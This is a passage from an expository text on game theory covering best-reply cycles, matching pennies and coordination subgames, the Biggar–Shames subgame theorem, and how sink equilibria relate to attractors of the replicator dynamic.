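Forgetting can also make overshooting permanent in the coordination game. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, a small difference between two players who keep missing each other shrinks by about 12% per round instead of growing. The players keep switching sides, each choosing one side with 99.6% probability in one round and the other in the next. Pangallo and colleagues set this cycle aside as unrealistic because it ends if one player accidentally shows the wrong side.

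### Ignoring forgone payoffs

Even in matching pennies, players can get stuck at a pure profile if they give little weight to payoffs they didn't receive. Suppose the winner earns 3 and the loser 1, and players have perfect memory. At HH, Column earns 1 and would have earned 3 with tails, but gives that 3 a weight of δ. If δ is below one third, each round at HH adds more to the attraction of heads than to that of tails. Column therefore keeps playing heads and losing, and Row, who is winning, has no reason to change. Similarly, players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can go on cooperating if δ is below three quarters, because a defector's payoff of 4 then counts for less than the 3 they receive.

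The arrows don't show this, because they are based on the difference between what a player earns and what the player could earn. The level of the payoffs also starts to matter. With the original payoffs of 1 and −1, the loser always prefers the other side, even when δ is zero, and play doesn't freeze.

### Best-reply cycles in larger games

In a 2019 companion study in *Science Advances*, Pangallo and colleagues, this time with Torsten Heinrich, examined how common loops like the one in matching pennies are when players have more strategies. They counted the loops that players enter when they take turns giving best replies, and measured each loop by the number k of strategies each player uses in it. The matching pennies loop has k = 2 and passes through four profiles.

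Adding up k over all the loops in a game gives a total L. If the game also has E pure equilibria, their estimate of how often learning fails to converge is

L / (L + E).

The 4×4 game described earlier, with one matching pennies loop and one pure equilibrium, has L = 2 and E = 1, so the estimate is two thirds. The estimate relies on each equilibrium and each strategy in a loop attracting an equal share of starting points, which is roughly right on average but not in every game.

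When payoffs are independent, the loops can be counted exactly. With N strategies per player, there are

(N choose k)² × k! × (k − 1)!

possible loops of size k, because each player's k strategies can be chosen freely and then linked in k!(k − 1)! ways. Each possible loop occurs with probability 1/N^(2k). For N = 2 and k = 2 this gives two loops with a probability of 1/16 each, the one game in eight that has the matching pennies graph. For large N, the average number of loops of size k approaches 1/k, so a large random game has half a matching pennies loop on average, and one pure equilibrium.

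Counting loops of every length, 84% of random games with 30 strategies per player have at least one, and 36% have no pure equilibrium. Loops are more common when the players' interests conflict. With ten strategies and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no loops. Wiese and Heinrich (2021) proved in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* that, for any given number of pure equilibria, the share of random games in which best responses always converge goes to zero as the number of players or strategies grows.

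To test whether the loops predict learning, Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player and ran six rules from 100 random starts in each:

- a form of reinforcement learning
- fictitious play
- the replicator dynamic, in small steps
- experience-weighted attraction with exact payoffs
- experience-weighted attraction with sampled moves
- a version in which each player predicts the opponent's next update and responds to that

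They grouped games with the same numbers of loops and equilibria and compared the predicted failure rate with the simulated one. For every rule, the loops accounted for more than three quarters of the variation between groups (weighted R² above 0.75). Fictitious play and reinforcement learning failed less often than predicted. Fictitious play did so because its averages can converge to mixed equilibria, which best replies cannot reach.

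The prediction is much less accurate for single games. Some runs failed to converge in games without any loops, and on average convergence under different rules coincided only about 60% of the time. The paths also didn't follow the loops closely. Much of the error comes from strategies that pay almost as much as the best reply. In the 4×4 game, Column's best reply at one point in the loop pays 16 and another strategy pays 15, so a slightly noisy player may choose the second, which lets play leave the loop and reach the equilibrium. When Pangallo and colleagues set the payoff of every best reply to 1 and all other payoffs to 0, the correlation rose almost to 1 for every rule except fictitious play.

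Games with random payoffs may be a poor guide to the games people play. Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach with the ecologist Robert May's work on random ecosystems, which were usually unstable when large. Real ecosystems often persist, so ecologists had to ask how they differ from random ones. The same question arises for auctions, markets and traffic.

### People in the laboratory

People differ in how much they remember. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games* (1997), Cheung and Friedman found that fictitious play described some subjects well and best response to the last move described others, while the rest fell in between. A single learning rule for everyone fitted the data significantly worse.

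For games of the matching pennies type, the best evidence comes from an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. Its 864 subjects played 12 different games for 200 rounds, in 108 groups of eight. Each group had four people in each role, and everyone met a random opponent from their group in every round. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, searched these data for cycles. They plotted the shares of players in the two roles who chose their first strategy as a point in the unit square. They then drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge and counted how many more times the point crossed it in one direction than in the other.

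In all 12 games, play went round the equilibrium in the direction of the arrows, and the result was statistically significant in 11. Groups completed between 1.3 and 12 net laps on average, so even the fastest cycle took about 17 rounds. The second hundred rounds had about as many laps as the first, and the size of the loops didn't change significantly.

Cycles were faster in the games where the replicator dynamic predicts faster cycles. But the distance of the equilibrium from the centre of the square predicted the speed about equally well, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the replicator dynamic could be a coincidence. The counts also can't show which side of the stability threshold the players were on, because play would keep cycling even if its rest point were stable. Random choices would keep pushing play away from that point, and it would rotate as it returned.

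In *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007), 40 subjects played matching pennies and 42 played a coordination game. Each subject played 20 matches, each with a new partner. After every round the match continued with probability 0.8, for an average of five rounds.

In matching pennies, the previous round's choices had no detectable effect on what players did next. Engle-Warnick found this surprising, because earlier experiments with such games usually showed that a player's successive choices were correlated. The cycles in Selten and Chmura's data took at least 17 rounds on average, so matches of about five rounds would hardly reveal them.

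The coordination game was the one with choices high and low and payoffs of 120, 90 and 0 cents. The share of players choosing high rose over the 20 matches, with some dips, but tended to fall within each match as players switched back to low, the safe option. Players earned an average of 92 cents per round, only 2 cents more than low guaranteed. They were moving towards the better equilibrium, which strong forgetting would remove, but had not settled there by the end.

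## Finding the two games inside larger games, from 2022

A 3×3 table contains nine 2×2 subgames. If there are no ties, each has one of four types of graph: matching pennies, coordination, one dominated strategy, or two dominated strategies. In a 2022 preprint, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023, Biggar and Shames showed how much of a two-player game's structure follows from which types occur in it. In this section, a matching pennies or coordination subgame is any 2×2 subgame with that graph, whatever its payoffs, and games have no ties unless stated otherwise.

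Every loop of four arrows is a matching pennies subgame. While the opponent's choice stays fixed, a player's strategies can be ranked by payoff, so one player's moves alone can't form a loop. Each player who moves in a loop must leave a strategy and later return to it, which takes at least two moves. As Biggar and Papadimitriou note, in a loop of four, two players therefore each switch back and forth between two strategies.

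### Games that share a graph with a potential or zero-sum game

A game is potential-type if it has the same preference graph as some game with an exact potential, and zero-sum-type if it has the same graph as some zero-sum game. Biggar and Shames found a simple test for each type.

A game is potential-type exactly when its graph has no cycle. As we saw in the section on potential games, a graph has no cycle exactly when we can give each profile a number P that rises along every arrow. The game in which each player's payoff is P then has an exact potential and the same arrows as the original game.

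A game is zero-sum-type exactly when its graph has no cycle after reflection, that is, after reversing all of one player's arrows. If reversing Column's arrows leaves no cycle, the reflected graph has a P, and the game that pays both players P has this reflected graph. Changing the sign of Column's payoffs reverses Column's arrows again, which restores the original graph. Row now receives P and Column receives −P, so the game is zero-sum. The same steps in the opposite order show that reflecting a zero-sum game gives a graph without cycles.

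These classes are much broader than the classes of potential games and zero-sum games, because they depend only on the order of each player's payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum-type whenever a win is better than a draw and a draw is better than a loss. This includes the version from the section on the replicator dynamic, in which a win gives 0.55, a loss gives −1, and the time averages never converge. The convergence results for zero-sum games therefore don't hold for every zero-sum-type game.

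Reflection turns coordination into matching pennies, which is a cycle, so a zero-sum game can't contain a coordination subgame. The payoffs show this directly. Suppose a 2×2 zero-sum game had the coordination graph:

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | a, −a | b, −b |
| Row: tails | c, −c | d, −d |

- Row prefers TT to HT, so d > b.
- Column prefers HH to HT, so −a > −b, which means b > a.
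- Row prefers HH to TH, so a > c.
- Column prefers TT to TH, so −d > −c, which means c > d.

Together these give d > b > a > c > d, which is impossible. In matching pennies, Column's two preferences are reversed, so the four conditions only require a and d to both be larger than b and c.

### Where several outcomes come from

The coordination game has two sink equilibria, and players may end up at either. The question of which one they will reach is called the equilibrium selection problem. Biggar and Shames prove that every two-player game with more than one sink equilibrium contains a coordination subgame.

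If a game has two sink equilibria, a profile from one cannot share a strategy with a profile from the other, because an arrow would join them and lead out of one of the sink equilibria. Any two such profiles are therefore opposite corners of a 2×2 subgame. Each of the other two corners is joined by an arrow to both profiles. Neither corner can belong to a sink equilibrium, because the arrow between it and the profile from the other one would again lead out of a sink equilibrium. Both corners therefore have only outgoing arrows, and a square in which two opposite corners have only outgoing arrows is the coordination graph.

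Every zero-sum-type game therefore has exactly one sink equilibrium and at most one pure Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, because a game with a coordination subgame can still have a single sink. A third strategy may give a player a profitable deviation from one of the subgame's two pure equilibria, as in the 2×3 example below.

The same argument limits the shape of the sink equilibrium. If a game has no coordination subgame, then whenever two profiles in its sink equilibrium differ in both players' strategies, the sink equilibrium also contains at least one of the other two profiles in the 2×2 subgame they span. Biggar and Shames call a set with this property a near-subgame.

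### The subgame theorem

Biggar and Shames's main result is that a two-player game with no matching pennies subgame and no coordination subgame is dominance-solvable. That is, if every 2×2 subgame has a dominated strategy, then repeatedly deleting dominated strategies from the whole game leaves a single profile.

The proof assumes that the game has neither kind of subgame and that no strategy is dominated, and derives a contradiction.

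1. Pick any strategy h of Column, and number Row's strategies from 1 (worst) to n (best) against h.
2. Strategy n does not dominate strategy 1, so Column must have another strategy k against which Row prefers 1 to n.
3. Suppose that Column prefers h to k when Row plays 1.
4. Let i be any strategy that is worse for Row than 1 against k. Against h, Row prefers i to 1, because 1 is the worst. If Column preferred k when Row plays i, the arrows would run from (1, k) to (1, h), (i, h), (i, k) and back to (1, k). That is a matching pennies subgame, so Column must prefer h when Row plays i. This includes the case i = n.
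5. Let j be any strategy that is better for Row than n against k. Against h, Row prefers n to j, because n is the best. If Column preferred k when Row plays j, then (j, k) and (n, h) would both be sinks of a 2×2 subgame. That is a coordination subgame, so Column must prefer h when Row plays j.
6. Against k, strategy 1 ranks above strategy n. Every strategy of Row therefore ranks below 1 or above n, if not both, so step 4 or step 5 applies to it. Column prefers h to k whatever Row does, which means that h dominates k. This contradicts the assumption that no strategy is dominated.

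If Column instead prefers k when Row plays 1, the same steps work with matching pennies and coordination swapped, and k dominates h.

For example, Row might have four strategies, ranked from worst to best as 1, 2, 3, 4 against h and as 3, 4, 1, 2 against k.

| Row's strategy | Column prefers h to k because |
|---|---|
| 1 | we assume it in step 3 |
| 3 | otherwise 1 and 3 would form matching pennies with h and k |
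| 4 | otherwise 1 and 4 would form matching pennies with h and k |
| 2 | otherwise 2 and 4 would form coordination with h and k |

The game therefore has a dominated strategy, which we can delete. Every 2×2 subgame of the smaller game is also a subgame of the original, so the argument applies again. We repeat the deletion until one player has a single strategy left. The other player's remaining strategies then form a ranking, and we delete all but the best.

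The proof also gives the stronger result that, in a game that is not dominance-solvable, every strategy that survives deletion belongs to a matching pennies or coordination subgame. That subgame must be matching pennies in a zero-sum-type game and coordination in a potential-type game. Every subgame in steps 4 and 5 contains h, so the argument uses only subgames that h belongs to. If h belonged to no matching pennies or coordination subgame, it would dominate another strategy or be dominated by one, which is impossible once no more deletions can be made. With ties, the theorem still holds if we also count subgames that would become matching pennies or coordination after breaking some ties.

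Shapley had proved a special case in 1964, in the paper that also presented his game in which fictitious play fails. As Biggar and Shames recount in their 2025 survey, he showed that a zero-sum game is dominance-solvable if every 2×2 subgame has a pure equilibrium. The proof uses the value of a zero-sum game, which is the payoff Row can guarantee. Shapley's condition rules out matching pennies, the only 2×2 graph without a pure equilibrium, and a zero-sum game can't contain coordination. In other games the condition is too weak, because the coordination game meets it but isn't dominance-solvable.

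The converse of the subgame theorem is false. For example, suppose Column in matching pennies gets a third option that pays two pennies whatever Row does, and Row slightly prefers heads against it. This option dominates Column's heads and tails, so the game is dominance-solvable even though it contains matching pennies.

A strategy can also belong to one of these subgames without being worth playing. Suppose instead that Column's third option is to show tails and throw away a tenth of a penny. Plain tails dominates this option. Yet heads and the wasteful tails form a matching pennies subgame with Row's two strategies, and following the arrows can lead from any of the six profiles to any other. From HH, for example, Column goes from −1 to 0.9 by switching to the wasteful tails. The game's only sink equilibrium therefore includes a dominated strategy. Biggar and Shames give a 2×3 graph with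 the same property as one reason the notion of a sink equilibrium needs refining.

The theorem also fails with three players. Suppose three people in a circle each choose heads or tails. Each prefers tails if the person on the left shows tails and the person on the right shows heads, and prefers heads otherwise. If we fix one person's choice, one of the other two always prefers the same side, so every 2×2 subgame has a dominated strategy. Nobody has a dominated strategy in the whole game, because each person's preference depends on what the others show. Improving moves can cycle forever through six profiles, alternating between one person showing tails and two. Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, uses a cube to draw a 2×2×2 game with the same properties.

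### Games of both types

A game that is both potential-type and zero-sum-type contains neither matching pennies nor coordination, so it is dominance-solvable. Legacci, in *A potential zero-sum game*, gives a 2×2 example:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: up | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Row: down | 3, −3 | 6, −6 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero. Row always gains 4 by switching from up to down, and Column always gains 3 by switching from right to left. The game therefore has an exact potential, with values 3 at (up, left), 0 at (up, right), 7 at (down, left) and 4 at (down, right). The only equilibrium is (down, left), and in Legacci's plot the replicator dynamic converges to it.

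The 2020 paper by Hwang and Rey-Bellet gives a stricter version of this result, about payoffs instead of arrows. If a game is strategically equivalent both to a potential game and to a zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. The 2×2 case follows from the numbers a, b, c and d in the section on potential games, which measure what each player gains by matching. The sums a + b and c + d must have the same sign in a game equivalent to a potential game and opposite signs in one equivalent to a zero-sum game, so in a game equivalent to both, the two sums must be zero. Row then gains as much by matching on heads as by mismatching on tails, so Row always prefers heads or always prefers tails, and the same goes for Column.

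The graph with one dominated strategy illustrates the wider scope of Biggar and Shames's result. Any game with this graph is both potential-type and zero-sum-type, but none is strategically equivalent to both a potential game and a zero-sum game. All twelve 2×2 arrow patterns with a dominated strategy belong to both types.

### Classifying a 2×3 game by hand

Consider the following game, in which Column has three strategies.

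| | Column: left | Column: middle | Column: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: up | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Row: down | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

When Row plays up, Column ranks right above middle and middle above left. When Row plays down, the order is reversed, so none of Column's strategies dominates another. Row prefers up against left and right but down against middle, so Row has no dominated strategy either. The game has three 2×2 subgames:

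- With left and middle, the arrows run from (up, left) to (up, middle), (down, middle), (down, left) and back. This is matching pennies.
- With middle and right, (down, middle) and (up, right) are both sinks. This is coordination.
- With left and right, Row prefers up in both cases, so down is dominated.

The game contains matching pennies, so it is not of the potential type, and it contains a coordination subgame, so it is not of the zero-sum type. The coordination subgame has two sinks, (up, right) and (down, middle), but the full game's only sink equilibrium is (up, right). At (down, middle), Column does better by switching to left.

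Every 2×3 graph without dominated strategies can be classified in this way. Column must rank the three strategies in opposite orders for Row's two choices, because otherwise one would dominate another. Each graph can then be written as three letters, which give Row's best replies (U for up, D for down) to Column's strategies, ordered from worst to best against up. Two of Column's strategies form matching pennies with Row's if their letters are U then D, and coordination if they are D then U. If the letters are the same, Row has a dominated strategy in that subgame. The letters for the game above are UDU.

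There are eight three-letter sequences, but UUU and DDD would mean that Row has a dominated strategy in the whole game. Swapping the names of Row's strategies reverses the list and exchanges U and D, so UUD, for example, becomes UDD. The remaining six sequences therefore describe three different graphs.

| Row's best replies | 2×2 subgames | Type |
|---|---|---|
| UUD or UDD | two matching pennies, one with a dominated strategy | zero-sum |
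| DUU or DDU | two coordination, one with a dominated strategy | potential |
| UDU or DUD | one of each | neither |

If the payoffs are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, one in eight 2×3 games has no dominated strategy. The three graphs are equally likely among these games.

When Column has four strategies, 14 sequences contain both letters. Swapping the names of Row's strategies leaves four unchanged (UUDD, UDUD, DUDU and DDUU) and pairs up the other ten, which makes nine graphs. For 3×3 games, Biggar and Shames counted the graphs by computer.

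| Size | Graphs without dominated strategies | Zero-sum type | Potential type | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2×3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2×4 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3×3 | 156 | 25 | 30 | 101 |

No graph in the table belongs to both types, because such a game would be dominance-solvable. Every 2×2 graph in the table is either matching pennies or coordination, but almost two thirds of the 3×3 graphs belong to neither type. Reflection turns one type into the other, but their totals differ at 3×3 because the count ignores the names of players and strategies, and two different graphs can have the same reflection once the names are dropped.

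### Cycles without matching pennies

In a 2×2 or 2×3 game, a graph without a matching pennies subgame has no cycle. At 3×3 this is no longer true. Among the 3×3 graphs without dominated strategies, exactly two have a six-cycle but no four-cycle. One is the graph of Shapley's game, in which the three profiles off the cycle are sources. In the other, they are sinks:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
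|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row: 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Row: 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The six-cycle runs through the cells with payoffs 1 and 0, and the three cells where both players get 2 are pure equilibria. Every 2×2 subgame includes at least one of these three cells. No cycle can pass through a source or a sink, so neither graph has a four-cycle. The subgame theorem then implies that every strategy belongs to a coordination subgame, and each graph has three.

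Reflecting Column's payoffs in either game gives the same graph, which Biggar and Shames call the reflected six-cycle:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Row: 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row: 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The three coordination subgames have become matching pennies, and there is no coordination subgame left. Yet no zero-sum game has this graph. If one did, Row's payoffs would have to satisfy

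r₁₁ > r₂₁ > r₂₂ > r₃₂ > r₃₃ > r₁₃ > r₁₁,

where r₂₁ is Row's payoff in row 2 and column 1. This is the same contradiction as in the coordination game, with six steps instead of four. It is the only 3×3 graph without dominated strategies that has no coordination subgame and is not zero-sum-type. Searching a game for the two 2×2 patterns can therefore prove that it is not potential-type or not zero-sum-type, but finding neither pattern is the only result that settles the structure of the whole game.

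Biggar and Shames conjecture that every strongly connected two-player graph, in which a path of arrows leads from every profile to every other, contains a four-cycle. The subgame theorem implies this for graphs with no coordination subgame. A strongly connected graph has no sink, so the game is not dominance-solvable and must contain matching pennies or coordination. If it has no coordination subgame, it must contain matching pennies, which is a four-cycle.

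The conjecture also holds whenever one player has only two strategies, because a shortest cycle then has length four. It holds for 3×3 games because, without a four-cycle, every profile off the six-cycle is a source or a sink. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a counterexample for larger games.

### Better replies and best replies

The results so far concern the preference graph, which includes every improving move. Many studies use the best-response graph instead, including the loop counts by Pangallo and colleagues in the previous section. The two graphs can give different predictions of where play ends, even in a zero-sum game. The table shows Row's payoffs in an example with three strategies per player, and Column's payoffs are the negatives of these.

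| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Row: 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row: 3 | −3 | −2 | 3 |

The middle cell is a pure equilibrium, since either player would do worse by switching strategy alone. No strategy is dominated. Biggar and Shames call this graph the Inner Diamond and prove that it is the only zero-sum-type 3×3 graph with a pure equilibrium and no dominated strategies.

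In the preference graph, the middle cell is the only sink equilibrium. From (1, 1), for example, Column can improve by switching to 2, and Row then improves by switching to 2 as well. But Column's best reply at (1, 1) is 3, after which Row's best reply is 3, then Column's is 1, and then Row's is 1. Starting there, players who take turns and always choose the best reply therefore cycle through the four corners forever. The best-response graph has two sink equilibria, the middle cell and this cycle.

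Fictitious play leaves the loop, even though each move is a best reply to the opponent's past play. If Column has used 1 and 3 equally often, Row's strategies 1 and 3 earn zero on average, while strategy 2 earns 1.5. Strategy 2 is therefore the best reply to the mixture, although it is not the best reply to 1 or 3 alone. By Robinson's theorem, the players' average play converges to the pure equilibrium.

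Something similar happens in the 2×3 zero-sum game from the first section, where best replies loop through only four of the six profiles. The loop leaves out the three-strategy player's middle option because it is never a best reply to a pure strategy. The equilibrium still gives that option positive probability, and fictitious play converges to that equilibrium.

Reversing every arrow of the Inner Diamond gives the Outer Diamond, which is also zero-sum-type. Its middle cell, (2, 2), is a source, and the other eight cells form its sink equilibrium. The Outer Diamond is the smallest zero-sum-type game whose sink equilibrium is a near-subgame but not a subgame. A subgame that included (1, 2) and (2, 1) would also have to include (2, 2).

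Biggar and Shames conclude that the preference graph models a game better than the best-response graph does, partly because the preference graph of a subgame is the part of the full graph that lies inside it. The best-response graph lacks this property, because a best reply in a subgame need not be one in the full game, and a subgame may contain none of the full game's best-response arrows. The subgame theorem relies on the preference graph's property, since it draws conclusions about the whole game from squares of four cells.

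The two graphs also differ in whether play ends. Milchtaich orders four properties, each of which implies the next, and the games in this section differ in which of them they have.

| Property | Game that has it but lacks the one above |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of improving moves ends at a pure equilibrium | |
| Every sequence of improving best replies ends at a pure equilibrium | the 3×3 game with a six-cycle and three sinks |
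| From every profile, some sequence of improving best replies reaches a pure equilibrium | the three people in a circle |
| From every profile, some sequence of improving moves reaches a pure equilibrium | the Inner Diamond |

The best-response graph and the preference graph differ more in large random games. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) studies two-player games in which each player has n strategies and the payoffs are random. In zero-sum games, the average number of separate best-response loops grows like ½ ln n, or about one more loop each time n grows sevenfold. Play that enters one of these loops never leaves it, but the preference graph of the same game still has only one sink equilibrium.

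Random zero-sum games rarely have a pure equilibrium when n, the number of strategies per player, is large. The probability is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, which falls from 2/3 at n = 2 to about one in 9,200 at n = 10. When both players instead receive the same random payoff, every best-response loop is a pure equilibrium, and the game has about n/2 of them on average.

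## How far the arrows predict learning, 2019 to 2026

The paths of a learning rule can be chaotic, but a computer can quickly find the sink equilibria of a payoff table by following arrows. In 2019 Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested using sink equilibria as a proxy for the long-run behaviour of learning, which they proposed to treat as the meaning of a game in place of the Nash equilibrium. Learning cannot always reach Nash equilibria. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), there is a game in which no dynamic both stays still at every equilibrium and leads every starting point to one.

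Their definition of long-run behaviour comes from the mathematician Charles Conley. A noisy path follows the learning rule but may make tiny jumps, separated by at least a fixed time. A state is chain recurrent if a noisy path leads from it back to itself, however small the jumps and however long the gaps must be. Two such states belong to the same chain component if noisy paths lead from each to the other. A sink chain component is one that noisy paths cannot leave. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) notes that noisy paths and true ones are indistinguishable on a computer with finite precision, so no finer prediction would survive rounding errors.

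A sink equilibrium is defined like a sink chain component, but with arrows in place of noisy paths. Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjectured that sink chain components always exist, and proposed sink equilibria as a substitute that is easy to compute.

### The two prototypes

An attractor is a set of states that all paths starting close enough to it approach uniformly. This means that, for any given distance, all these paths are within that distance of the set after some common time. The whole square is trivially an attractor of any 2×2 game, so here "attractor" means one that contains no smaller attractor.

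In the coordination game under the replicator dynamic, a player's small probability of showing tails near HH shrinks to about a seventh in each unit of time. If that probability also jumped up by one percentage point every unit, it would never get much above 1.2%. Paths with jumps this small therefore stay near HH, and the same holds for TT. The centre and the two mismatched corners are also chain recurrent, because play stands still there, but a tiny jump can move play away from them. The game has five chain components, and the two that are sinks, HH and TT, match its two sink equilibria.

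In matching pennies, a noisy path can follow a closed loop for as long as required, jump to a slightly larger one, and repeat this until it reaches the edge of the square. It can return the same way. On the edge, it slows down at each corner, and a tiny jump puts it on the next side. Every point is therefore reachable from every other, and the only attractor is the whole square. The only sink equilibrium consists of all four profiles, so it again matches the attractor, but this prediction doesn't rule out any outcome.

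### What the arrows determine

Biggar and Shames proved that sink chain components always exist under the replicator dynamic and that each contains a sink equilibrium. The replicator dynamic has no attractor among the states where every strategy has positive probability, because it preserves volume there. Any attractor therefore includes states where some strategy is unused. In those states the players are playing a smaller game, and repeating the argument for smaller and smaller games shows that the attractor contains a profile. Play follows the arrows along the sides, so the attractor also contains every profile that can be reached from that one by following arrows, and hence a whole sink equilibrium. Different attractors don't overlap, so a game has at most as many attractors as sink equilibria.

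Biggar and Shames prove that any attractor containing a sink equilibrium also contains what they call its content, the set of mixed strategies under which only the sink equilibrium's own profiles can occur. The content is the whole square in matching pennies, the single corner HH in the coordination game, and the six sides joining the profiles of the cycle in Shapley's game.

If the sink equilibrium is a subgame, its content is exactly the attractor. This settles the question for every potential-type game, in which the attractors are the pure equilibria. Their results also settle it for every two-player game without ties in which one player has only two strategies. Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink equilibria and sink chain components correspond one to one in all games. The answer also mattered in practice, because α-rank, a method Omidshafiei and co-authors published in 2019, uses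 sink equilibria to rank game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, on the premise that they approximate the outcomes of the replicator dynamic well.

### Zero-sum games

A zero-sum game has only one sink equilibrium, but it need not be a subgame. In the Outer Diamond, it consists of every cell except the middle one. Biggar and Shames (2023) proved in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* that the content of the sink equilibrium is the replicator dynamic's unique attractor in every zero-sum game.

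The reason is easiest to see in the probabilities of whole profiles. The joint gain from profile q towards profile p is the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone from their strategy in q to their strategy in p. Under the replicator dynamic, the probability of p grows at a rate equal to the average joint gain towards p over the profiles the players are currently using.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the joint gain from q towards p is always minus the joint gain from p towards q. The Outer Diamond, which is the Inner Diamond with the signs of its payoffs reversed, is an example. From its middle cell, Row and Column each gain 1 by switching to strategy 1, so the joint gain towards (1,1) is 2. From (1,1) towards the middle cell, Row gains 2 by switching to strategy 2 but Column loses 4 by doing the same, so the joint gain is −2. Because of this antisymmetry, the probabilities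 of all the profiles behave like one population playing a larger symmetric zero-sum game.

The total probability of the sink equilibrium changes only through exchanges with outside profiles, because exchanges between two of its own profiles cancel. If an outside profile and an inside profile differ in one strategy, they exchange probability along an arrow, which always points into the sink equilibrium. If an outside profile p and an inside profile h differ in both strategies, they are opposite corners of a 2×2 subgame. When the other two corners are both in the sink equilibrium, both players' moves from p towards h follow arrows into it, and the joint gain is positive. When only one is, the exchanges along the two diagonals have a positive sum. When neither is, the exchange may move probability out of the sink equilibrium, but its size is the product of two small probabilities. The total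 therefore rises near the content.

Under the theorem, the attractor doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, but it can be larger than the set where play ends up. If Column in matching pennies gets a third option, showing tails and also handing Row a tenth of a penny, the game is still zero-sum. Plain tails always pays Column a tenth of a penny more than the third option, so the ratio of the third option to plain tails in Column's mix shrinks like e^(−0.1t). From every start that uses all the options, play therefore approaches the original square. But paths of arrows lead from each of the six profiles to every other, so the attractor is the whole strategy space.

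The two facts are compatible because play does not approach the square uniformly. Suppose play starts near HH, with generous tails at one in a million and plain tails at one in a trillion. Column wants to switch away from heads, and generous tails takes over first because it is more common. Play then moves far from the square, and plain tails needs about 138 units of time to catch up. Starting mixtures like this, which lead away from the square, exist arbitrarily close to it.

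Biggar and Shames give a 3×3 zero-sum game where raising one payoff from 3 to 4 changes which 2×2 subgame play ends up in, while the arrows and the attractor stay the same. They count this as an advantage, since a small error in the payoffs does not change the prediction. The prediction is less precise as a result.

### Why the conjecture fails

Outside zero-sum games, the content of a sink equilibrium can be too small. A coordination game inside a larger game is enough to cause this.

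| | Column: heads | Column: tails | Column: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Row: tails | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row: pass | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

No arrow leads into TH, and the other eight profiles are all reachable from one another, so those eight form the only sink equilibrium. Its content is the set of states in which Row never plays tails or Column never plays heads. The heads and tails strategies alone form a coordination game whose sinks are HH and TT.

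At HT both players want to switch. If only one switches at a time, play moves to HH or TT, which are both in the sink equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, both players shift at once. If they start near HT, each with the same small chance of playing the other side, play follows the diagonal to the point where both show heads half the time, as in the coordination game. TH has a probability of one quarter at that point, so the point lies outside the content. This happens however close to HT the players start, so any attractor that contains HT must also contain the diagonal. The content is therefore not an attractor.

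The attractor is not the content of any larger set of profiles either, so listing profiles cannot describe its shape. A larger set would have to include TH, which repels play in every direction and so lies outside the attractor.

Biggar and Papadimitriou, who disproved the conjecture in 2025, call a point like HT a local source. A local source belongs to the content of a sink equilibrium but repels play within some subgame that the content does not cover. They prove that if a sink equilibrium has a local source, its content is not an attractor.

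A local source can also merge two sink equilibria into one attractor. In their three-player example, the relevant part is a game in which everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players show heads, and nothing otherwise. From TTT, any single player gains by switching to heads, and play then stops, because a second switch would make the number even. HHH is also a sink, but no path of arrows leads there from TTT. If all three show heads with the same probability w, however, the replicator equation becomes

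w′ = w(1−w)(2w−1)²,

which is never negative. Play rises from near TTT to w = ½ and stops, and the slightest push upwards sends it on to HHH. When a larger game places TTT in one sink equilibrium and HHH in another, any attractor that contains the first must contain the second.

The construction is more roundabout with two players, because a two-player game with both a source and a sink always has a path of arrows from the source to the sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou link several 2×2 subgames. Play moves from a local source in one sink equilibrium to the mixed equilibrium of one subgame, passes the mixed equilibria of two more, and ends in the second sink equilibrium. For suitable payoffs the game has two sink equilibria but one attractor, so the number of sink equilibria is only an upper limit on the number of attractors.

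### Conditions on the payoffs

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which the prediction is right. In every 2×2 subgame with exactly three corners in a sink equilibrium, the joint gain towards the corner outside the equilibrium from the corner opposite it must not be positive. They call a sink equilibrium that meets this condition pseudoconvex, and its content is an attractor. The 3×3 game above fails the condition because the joint gain from HT towards TH is 1 + 1 = 2. Zero-sum games always meet it, by the cancellation described earlier. Shapley's game just meets it, since the joint gain is 1 − 1 = 0 in every such subgame. A computer can check the condition quickly because it involves only 2×2 subgames.

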